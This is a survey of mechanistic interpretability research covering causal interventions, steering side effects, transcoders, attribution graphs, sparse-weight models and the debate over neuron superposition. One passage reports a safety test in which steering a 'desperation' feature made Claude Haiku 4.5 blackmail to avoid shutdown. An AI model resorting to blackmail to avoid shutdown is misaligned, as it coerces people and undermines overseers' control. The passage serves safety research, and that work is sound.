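The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark includes part of RAVEL in its second track, which tests methods for locating a variable inside an activation. Other tasks in the track concern whether an addition carries a one and the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice list. Arad and colleagues report the results of the 2025 competition, in which one team entered two methods. Both extend DAS by passing the features through a nonlinear squashing function during training, and one also adds a small MLP. The table shows the percentage of swaps in Llama-3.1 that gave the expected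 output at each method's best layer.

| What the method swaps | Continent | Country | Language | Carried one | Place of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 62 | 53 | 57 | 45 | 68 |
| Coordinates chosen by a learned mask | 80 | 59 | 64 | 58 | 73 |
| Sparse autoencoder features chosen by a learned mask | 72 | 57 | 57 | 55 | 65 |
| Directions from DAS | 83 | 64 | 70 | 65 | 91 |
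| DAS with squashing | 89 | 79 | 79 | 65 | – |
| DAS with squashing and an MLP | 89 | 78 | 79 | – | 94 |

Swapping the whole activation gave low scores on the three RAVEL attributes, probably because it changes all the city's attributes at once. Selecting sparse autoencoder features to swap did worse than selecting the activation's own coordinates. DAS did better than both, which may be explained by its ability to learn any direction that produces the expected outputs. The new methods improved on DAS by 6 to 15 points on the RAVEL attributes, but more than a fifth of the country swaps still failed.

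Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible nonlinear method can find almost any feature, even one the model doesn't have. A probe that learns to compute the answer itself has the same problem. The version with the MLP did no better on RAVEL than the simpler one, so its extra flexibility doesn't explain the gains there, but neither has passed a test that would rule out the problem.

### Can a swap create the signal it seems to find?

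Makelov and colleagues argue that even ordinary DAS can mislead. They illustrate this with a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units are h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The output ignores h₁, so the input reaches it only through h₃. The output would respond to a change in h₂, but h₂ is always zero, so they call it dormant.

If we swap the component along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, we change h₂ as well as h₁. The component differs between the runs because h₁ differs, but the swap adds this difference along the halfway direction, which points partly along h₂.

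| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, after the swap | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output is 5, the same as if the swap had replaced the input. But h₃, the only unit that normally passes on the input, hasn't changed. The swap took a difference that normally has no effect on the output and made it change the output through a path that the network never otherwise uses.

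MLP layers can contain many such directions. In GPT-2 small, an MLP's 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activation space have no effect on later computation. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on the MLP in layer 8, which lies between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Movers but contributes little to the circuit. They then removed the part of the learned direction that can't affect the MLP's output and repeated the swap. If the model used the direction, removing that part should make little difference.

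They did the same for the direction in the residual stream, removing the part that has no effect on the Name Movers' queries. The table shows how much of the logit difference each swap removed. A value above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| What they swapped | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
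| Only the part that can have an effect | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part they had removed | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The residual stream direction passes this test, but the MLP direction doesn't. Swapping the MLP's whole activation even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction with a stronger effect than the original. Random weights can't contain anything the model learned about positions, so a strong effect doesn't show that the MLP carries this signal.

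They found similar directions for facts in GPT-2 XL. A swap along one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output. They showed that such a swap is closely related to a common method of editing facts by changing a layer's weights. This could explain why that method works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

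Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". In their view, the results are facts about how activations vary, and nothing requires the natural variation in activations to avoid directions that later parts ignore. They also make several objections to the evidence:

- The direction in the MLP changed the answer in only 4.2% of swaps, which they regard as finding nothing.
- The percentage of the logit difference removed can be misleading. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half of the logit difference is gone, but the answer is the same.
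- For facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction found this way may do no more than make the model return the second prompt's answer.
- The test can reject a direction that the network does use. In the copying network, removing the part of the h₃ direction that can't affect the output lowers the result of the swap from 5 to 1.8.

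The second objection is correct in general but weak here. GPT-2 small starts with a logit difference of about 3.5, so removing 46.7% of it lowers the odds in favour of the right name from about 33:1 to between 6:1 and 7:1. Makelov and colleagues also point out that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a component that removes half of the logit difference matters even if it can't change the answer alone. The third objection is stronger, but it doesn't apply to the test on names, which used new sentences.

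The calculation behind the fourth objection wrongly leaves the remaining part of the h₃ direction shorter than length 1, although a swap along a direction requires a vector of length 1. With the correct length, the output is 5 again, and the h₃ direction passes. But the misleading direction then passes too, because only one direction in the copying network affects its output, and both tests use it. So this network can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues note that the labels "dormant" and "used" are artificial in this example, since rotating the hidden units can exchange them. The MLP in GPT-2 small has 768 outputs, so the test has a better chance of telling directions apart there.

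The two groups largely agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues obtained 4% accuracy in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, close to Makelov and colleagues' figures, and both groups think the MLP carries little position information. Whichever group is right, a successful swap along a learned direction doesn't establish that the model normally uses that direction, as Makelov and colleagues warn. Swapping the whole component as well is a useful check. If swapping the whole component has no effect but swapping part of it does, the component may contain two signals that normally cancel, or the partial swap may have created a new signal. Makelov and colleagues consider the first explanation implausible as a general rule, because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would need to contain such a pair.

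*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats this as part of a wider problem, finding that many kinds of intervention produce activations unlike those the network normally has. In the copying network, for example, h₂ is normally always 0, but the swap sets it to 2. Such a departure can be harmless if later parts of the network don't respond to it, or it can activate a hidden pathway that appears to confirm the researcher's hypothesis. It can also change behaviour in ways that the experiment doesn't detect. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), harmless departures are hard to distinguish from misleading ones in real networks because nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason.

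### Steering and leakage

Steering carries a similar risk, because the experimenter chooses how much to add and can easily add more than the model would ever produce. It also affects any feature whose direction overlaps with the one being added. If the unit directions u and v have a cosine similarity of 0.4, adding 5v raises the projection onto v by 5 and the projection onto u by 5 × 0.4 = 2. If v stands for "French" and u for "accented letters", a change in the output could come from the 5 units of "French" or the 2 units of "accented letters".

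An experimenter who knows about u can correct for the overlap by adding 5(v − 0.4u), which leaves the reading along u unchanged and still raises the reading along v by 4.2. This works only for overlapping features that the experimenter has already identified, and it doesn't help if later parts of the model use v itself for several purposes.

A steering experiment therefore needs several controls:

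- **Random directions of the same length.** Any large change to an activation can disturb the output.
- **Several strengths, including ones within the feature's normal range.** An effect that appears only at ten times the normal activation is weak evidence about what the feature does on ordinary text.
- **Outputs that the feature shouldn't affect.** If steering "French" also changes the tense or the topic, the label is incomplete or the direction overlaps with others.
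- **Directions for closely related features.** If "accented letters" has the same effect as "French", the experiment hasn't told them apart.

Comparing learned features with random directions matters even when the features seem good by other measures. Shi and colleagues cite work on sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

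### Features that don't interact but still have side effects

Most steering studies measure one concept at a time, so they can't detect side effects on other concepts. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with known labels for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (three values) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

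By the usual correlational measures, the features looked well separated. Most of them predicted only one concept, although each concept was spread over about ten features. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected steering to be selective. For each value of each concept, they took the feature that correlated with it most strongly and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. They then used probes on the model's last layer to measure how much the log-odds of every value changed. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so changes in them can be added more sensibly than changes in probability.)

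The selectivity score divides the change in the intended value by the sum of the changes in all the values of the other concepts. The average score was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model, the type of autoencoder and the training data. A score of 0.25 means that the side effects added up to four times the intended effect. For a domain such as science, that sum covers seven values, so the average side effect was roughly 17% to 57% of the intended one. Side effects of that size are still too large to support the conclusion that a feature stands for one concept. A few features did much better, with scores of up to 1.29.

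When Mueller and colleagues steered two features together, the combined effect matched the sum of their separate effects almost perfectly (R² between 0.98 and 1.00) at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum activation. The features were disjoint in the sense that neither altered the other's effect. However, steering a single feature still changed several concepts.

Suppose steering feature A raises "science" by 2 and "positive" by 1, while steering feature B raises "science" by 1 and "positive" by 2. If steering both features raises each concept by 3, their effects add exactly, but neither feature controls only one concept. Researchers have fewer combinations to test when features don't interact, but they can't infer what each feature does from the lack of interaction.

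The side effects may occur because Mueller and colleagues chose features by their correlation with the input. They cite earlier work which found that the features that detect a concept in the input are nearly all different from those that control it in the output. They also tried choosing features by their estimated effect on the output. The steering strength may be another reason for the side effects. Mueller and colleagues computed the selectivity scores at five times the maximum activation, where the probes may be less reliable, so a score at ordinary strengths would be a useful check. The sentences also came from a grammar, which makes them much less varied than ordinary text.

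### Making directions nearly orthogonal

If overlap causes leakage, reducing the overlap should help. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, support this with a theorem about a simplified model in which the output depends on a linear function of the features. They compare the output after an ideal change to one feature with the output after a real change along its direction. Their upper limit on the average squared gap between the two consists of a baseline, which is present without any steering, and a term proportional to

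δ² × (sum of squared cosines with all other features).

δ is the steering strength. In the earlier example, δ is 5 and the only overlapping feature has a cosine of 0.4, so the term is 25 × 0.16 = 4, the square of the 2 units that leaked. Doubling δ quadruples the term. Small overlaps can also add up. For example, 16 features with cosines of 0.1 together contribute as much as one with a cosine of 0.4.

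To test the idea, Miller and colleagues took a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features and trained it further with a penalty on overlapping directions. They inserted it after layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, so that all information had to pass through it, and fine-tuned the model on mathematical problems with the autoencoder in place. They identified 12 features for men's first names. In 30 word problems, they switched off the feature for the name in the text and added the feature for another name, which made 3,960 combinations.

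The new name appeared in the model's solution 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2% of the time without a penalty. The model solved the problems about equally well in both cases. In another example, replacing the feature for "Mike" with one related to aquariums made the model write about Aquaman, but it still reached the correct answer, 624 pages.

The evidence that side effects became smaller is weaker. Miller and colleagues measured how much of the original solution's wording survived a swap. The share was 76.3% without a penalty, 74.6% and 73.0% with the two weaker penalties, and 77.3% with the strongest. A measure based on which features were active showed the same pattern, so reducing the overlap did not steadily reduce the side effects. The task was also an easy test, because the answer to a word problem doesn't depend on the person's name, as Miller and colleagues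 acknowledge.

Miller and colleagues mainly show that a swap reaches its target more often in a model trained for that purpose. This is compatible with the results of Mueller and colleagues, who measured effects on other concepts in unmodified models. When features have orthogonal directions, changing one doesn't change the reading of another. But even the ideal change in the theorem can affect several outputs if later parts of the model use the feature for several things.

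### Predicting the effect from later connections

If side effects depend on how later parts of the model use a feature, examining those parts might help predict what steering will do. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary notes from May, tests this idea. When a prompt asks for the colour of grass, two learned features, A and B, are active, and both seem to mean "green". They respond to similar text and directly promote words for green. Suppressing B changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing A has no effect.

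Feature A connects mostly to later features for hex codes, the strings of digits and letters that represent colours in computer code. Feature B connects to later features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The researchers therefore predicted that A would matter if the prompt asked for a hex code. When they asked for the hex value of green and suppressed A, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). Like the experiment on names and positions, this test distinguishes two accounts by using a prompt for which they predict different results.

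Anthropic then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely they were to have this effect. In the table, a score of 0 means that the model always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average position of the right feature |
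|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it promotes directly | 0.446 |
| Activating text, plus its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were hardly better than guessing. Adding the later connections helped more than adding the promoted words, but the improvement was modest. In a group of five, a score of 0.355 corresponds to an average rank of about 2.4, compared with 3 for guessing. With only ten groups, even this difference is uncertain.

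The researchers also applied the method to a safety test in which an AI assistant can use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the test and refuses to take part. Of several features related to desperation, only one had connections suggesting that it leads the model to act on desperation rather than discuss it. It was also the only one that made the model resort to blackmail when steered.

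## Finer units: learned features, neurons and sparse-weight models

The two "green" features in Anthropic's experiment were much smaller units than attention heads, yet researchers could not tell from the usual descriptions which one the model used to name the colour of grass. Finer units could still save a lot of work, because if every unit in a circuit acted on a single feature, finding the circuit would also identify the features, leaving only their labels to check. Researchers have looked for such units in auxiliary models, in the neurons of ordinary models, and in models trained to have very few connections.

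### Circuits of learned features

Marks and colleagues (2025) built circuits whose nodes are the learned features of sparse autoencoders. They tested the method on subject–verb agreement, a benchmark that Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, later reused. Each pair of prompts differs in whether the subject is singular or plural, and the metric is the logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms. Leaving out a constant, the autoencoder rewrites each activation as

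activation = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + error,

where fᵢ is how active feature i is, dᵢ is its direction, and the error is whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Integrated gradients estimates how much each feature affects the metric, and the features with the highest scores form the circuit.

Because the sum includes the error, the model runs exactly as it did before. The error is also a node, and it joins the circuit if its score is high enough. In that case, the behaviour depends on something the learned features don't describe.

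Connections between these features are harder to describe than the features themselves, because the path from one to another usually runs through an MLP, whose response to one feature depends on everything else in its input. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the MLP's computation. Each of its features affects later ones through a weighted sum if attention and normalisation stay fixed.

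### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used transcoders to produce attribution graphs, the kind whose features Birardi and Paulo grouped with probe prompts. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Substituting it for the MLPs gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the largest replacement had 10 million features and matched the original's most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. They had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

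That is still too far from the original, so Ameisen and colleagues built a local replacement model for each prompt they studied. They added error terms for the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLPs' output, and fixed the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt. The local model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

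The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. The strength of an edge is the source's activation multiplied by the weight connecting it to the target. For example, a source with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2. If two other sources contribute 1.5 and −0.5, the target receives 3 in total. It becomes active if that total exceeds its threshold. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph can't show what produced them.

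Even a short prompt can give millions of edges. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or through other nodes. It typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain, so the researchers group similar features by hand into "supernodes". They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

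In one of their examples, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different forms and contexts, and all three lead to the same later features for writing a "D". The researchers therefore treat them as one unit, because the word's first letter is what matters here. On a prompt about cameras, the same features would presumably matter because of the word's meaning. A learned feature can therefore have one clear label and still contribute different information to different tasks.

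Some learned features don't have one clear label either. In the graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the supernode for Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan". Ameisen and colleagues included it because it plays a relevant role on this prompt.

They then checked the graphs by intervening on the original model. They usually reversed the sign of every activation in a supernode and measured the effect on later features and on the answer. On "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph had separate paths for the last digit and for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the 6 disrupted the last-digit path, left the size path mostly intact, and changed the answer from 95 to 98. This is consistent with the model now adding 9 to 9 in the last place, but suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 that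 the same reasoning predicts. The graph correctly predicted which path would change, but not the exact answer.

These checks also kept attention fixed, as the graphs do, so the checks and the graphs would both miss the main effect of the S-Inhibition Heads in IOI, as RelP would.

### Dividing an attention head

A head can also be treated as a collection of smaller units. Singular value decomposition writes the matrix that determines what the head copies as

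M = σ₁p₁q₁ᵀ + σ₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …,

with at most 64 terms for a head of 64 dimensions. Each term reads how much of the direction q is present at the attended position and writes that amount, multiplied by σ, along the direction p. Suppose one term in an S-Inhibition Head carried the name and another carried the position. Patching the terms separately would then show that this head carries both, which patching four whole heads together could not.

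The decomposition doesn't guarantee such a neat division, because it always gives perpendicular directions, chosen by the size of their effect in the matrix, whatever features the model uses. If the directions for name and position overlap, several terms may each carry information about both. Although the terms are smaller than heads, researchers still need to test them by varying one feature at a time.

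The decomposition also covers only what the head copies. Kamath and colleagues (2025) addressed where heads attend by calculating how pairs of learned features contribute to attention scores. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) regard this as progress but point out that the contributions are usually spread over many heads and don't form simple circuits.

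### When the replacement computes something else

Learned features can misrepresent the original model by leaving information out or by producing the right output through a different method.

Autoencoders used to lose important information from a model's activations. Bushnaq (2024, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Error nodes restore the lost information without explaining it.

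A replacement that gets the output right by a different method is harder to notice. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated this with a network that computes the absolute value of each number in a list:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. On varied data, a transcoder learned almost exactly these features, two for each position in the list. Olah then made one input, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a feature that recognised this input as a whole and produced the whole answer. The original network has no such feature, but the transcoder's training rewards having few active features, and one is fewer than three.

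The difference shows up when the input changes slightly. Suppose the memorising feature outputs ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) in each of the first three positions and no other feature is active. On (1, 1, 1) it correctly gives (1, 1, 1). On (0.9, 1, 1) it gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), but the network gives (0.9, 1, 1). A graph of the original input would suggest that the network had memorised that input, and comparing outputs on it would not reveal the mistake.

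To fix this, Olah proposes training the transcoder to also match the network's Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the example, the memorising feature makes all three outputs depend on x₁, while in the network only y₁ does. Matching the Jacobian removed the memorising feature in the toy model but left some of the other features slightly distorted. Olah presents these results as preliminary and thinks an exact match may be undesirable in real models, where superposition would blur the Jacobian.

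Cross-layer transcoders can also skip intermediate steps of a computation, because their features can write to several layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this in a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The network's first layer computes the two XORs, and the second combines the results. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly, so its circuit had one step instead of the network's two. Transcoders trained separately on each layer's output kept both steps.

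The training penalty favours this shortcut. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues used, the penalty depends on the length of a feature's concatenated output vectors. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the concatenated vector has length √4 = 2. Four features that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have a total length of 4. The penalty also rises more and more slowly as a feature's contribution grows, which favours the single feature further.

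The two kinds of transcoder can also give different accounts of how a real model works. Gemma-2-2B completes a passage from a well-known software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", with "sell". Results from a cross-layer transcoder suggested that the model looks up the memorised text almost directly from its words. Results from per-layer transcoders suggested that it also uses general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Steering these verb features changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence, which supports the second account. But nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from the toy model.

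### Large connections with little effect

An attribution graph describes only one prompt. It would be more useful to read a unit's role from the model's weights, which are the same for every prompt. The weight between two learned features is the dot product of the direction one writes and the direction the other reads. Because of superposition, many of these directions overlap even when the features are unrelated, which creates connections called interference weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, say that avoiding these weights was the main reason for studying graphs of single prompts.

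In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer. They expanded its 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million direct weights between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs. The largest weight directly from the token "IN" to the output promotes "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

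They therefore measured each weight's effectiveness, which is roughly how much removing it would change the model's output, and its helpfulness, which is how much removing it would raise the prediction error. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Large weights can mislead in other ways. One feature responded to line breaks, but its largest positive inputs came from positions in the text. Further position information arriving through attention almost cancelled these inputs.

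Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the prediction error by only 0.01 nats (from about 3.3 at the end of training), and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. That still leaves about 50 million weights for a one-layer model. Nearly half of a random sample of weights were helpful on average, so a better measure of effectiveness probably wouldn't reduce the number of weights much further. Turner and colleagues think progress is more likely to come from a better choice of units.

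### Models trained with few connections

Instead of translating an existing model into finer units, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. Each neuron in such a model has only a few input and output connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many units.

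They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other node was fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model with the same overall prediction error. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

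One of these circuits, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, chooses the quotation mark that closes a string. One unit in the first MLP detects any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the answer. Within the head, one channel helps determine where it attends and another determines what it copies.

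Gao and colleagues used a circuit for nested lists to predict a mistake on new inputs. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full model did make this mistake on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the explanation because the prediction came from the circuit, not from examples of the mistake.

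Even in sparse-weight models, a unit can have more than one function. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues found that some of the circuit's nodes keep the same meaning on general code and others don't. In circuits for harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

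Interpreting each circuit by hand took about a day, including manual patching experiments to check the labels. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for training and use as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. To try to get around this, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and mapped the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. They describe these results as preliminary. Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori, who found that circuits in weight-sparse models can be small and interpretable yet unfaithful to the model's computation.

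### Ordinary neurons

Arora and colleagues argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early, partly because many earlier studies compared learned features with the MLP's output instead of its neurons' activations, which come one step earlier. The output is a vector in the residual stream, where the choice of axes is arbitrary. But the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which encourages features to align with individual neurons.

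In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits for subject–verb agreement were about 100 times smaller when their nodes were neuron activations rather than coordinates of the MLP's output. With integrated gradients, learned features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons did, but Arora and colleagues closed the gap by using RelP instead. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing them eliminated almost all of the model's preference for the right verb. This fits Li and Subramani's finding that circuits of neurons and circuits of learned features were about equally specific to their tasks. Neurons also need no auxiliary model, so there is no error from one to account for.

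Arora and colleagues then traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and selected 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The researchers could change the model's top answer by scaling the activations of any group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

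The experiment shows that small groups of neurons can have understandable effects, but not that the whole circuit is understandable, because the researchers left 234 of its 257 neurons out of their account. They think a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### The dispute over superposition

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) makes a broader claim. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in the subject, and co-wrote *Zoom In*, which helped popularise the idea of superposition. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and argues in it that the field misread its best-known examples.

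One of them was a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah took this to mean that the network stored "car" in a combination of neurons for later layers to read. Cammarata now says that nothing reads that combination and that he knows of no other published circuit that shows this. When the architecture was improved in several ways, with the same training data and number of parameters, 99–100% of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular kinds, and did not combine unrelated things.

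For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these counted units had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata attributes much of the remaining variety to neurons whose function gradually broadens to related things. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

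The figures come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and criteria have changed since then, so comparing that result with the newer figures can't show how much cleaner the neurons themselves have become.

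The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero raised the prediction error by only 2.9%. The researchers also traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but some were truly polysemantic.

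AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a judge model used the descriptions to tell passages that activated the neuron from random ones with 95% accuracy. This comparison is easy because random text contains few near misses, as Gurnee and colleagues' paper-title detector illustrates. A harder test switched off the real neuron and used the description to simulate its strong activations. The simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

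Research from outside Goodfire supports part of this. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. However, a neuron can serve unrelated purposes at different times. One neuron in Llama 3.1 promotes the word "John" when the prompt is about a password cracker called John the Ripper, and also when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. This counts as two purposes if we classify the neuron by the facts it helps to recall, but only one if we classify it by its output.

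Critics have mainly questioned how far the results generalise. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group writing as inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 models. They measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token for the error to rise by no more than 2.9%.

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
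| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The 92.2% figure also excludes the neurons of an expert that processes every token. When these are included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. These results show that a complete account of a large model's behaviour on even one token would be very long. They don't show that each neuron has several functions, since a larger model may use more neurons with one function each. The group plans a separate test of the 90% figure.

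testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises the question of which prompts to test. Part of the purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, and a neuron with one job on common text may have another in a rare context.

Linsefors (2026) takes an intermediate position in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. This view would reconcile much of the evidence. The neurons could be nearly as clean as Goodfire reports while the connections between them still contained interference, because they pass through the crowded residual stream.

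The most direct evidence for superposition among neurons would be a feature that a later component reads from a combination of neurons whose other functions are unrelated. The three neurons that together identify "social security" are a candidate, but Gurnee and colleagues showed only that a probe can read the combination. An experimenter could change the combined signal while keeping each neuron within its normal range, and check whether later components respond as they do to the phrase itself. Searches across many features and models should find many such cases if superposition is common, and very few if Cammarata is right. If Cammarata is right, neurons in smaller models should also have broader functions rather than more unrelated ones.

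Researchers could label random samples of neurons and learned features from the same model, then use the labels to predict the effects of ablations on rare contexts and near-miss prompts. If the neuron labels predicted these effects as well as the feature labels did, there would be little reason to train an auxiliary model for this purpose.

Some units with several roles would remain under either view. If superposition is common, researchers need learned features, and some of those respond to unrelated things or affect several concepts when steered. If Goodfire is right, only a small share of units have several roles, but circuits of neurons have many more parts than circuits of heads. At Cammarata's rates, the 257 neurons in the Dallas circuit would include about 18 with two related jobs and 5 to 10 that nobody understands yet. If 90% of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit have several roles,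 that is about 23. The comparison is rough because the rates come from a different model and may not hold for neurons selected for their importance. But it suggests that finer units may not reduce the number of ambiguous components by much, even if each one has fewer possible roles. The 18 neurons would need one contrast each, and the 5 to 10 don't yet have a list of candidate roles to test.

Units with a single role can also have the wrong label. The "Dallas" group in that circuit consists of two neurons whose automatic descriptions are "primarily Houston" and "various Texas locations". Asking the same question about Houston would show whether the group represents Dallas or any city in Texas.

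## Tests against known answers, and automated testing

Researchers can't measure how often they mislabel the components of an ordinary language model, because they have no known correct labels to compare theirs with. Some have therefore built transformers that follow a known procedure, to test whether a method recovers it. AI agents now do part of the labelling, and testing them on these transformers is one of the few ways to check their accuracy.

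### Building a transformer with a known circuit

Tracr (Lindner et al., 2023) is a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match what attention heads and MLPs can do. One program computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x" at each position. For the input "c, x, a", the correct output is 0, ½, ⅓.

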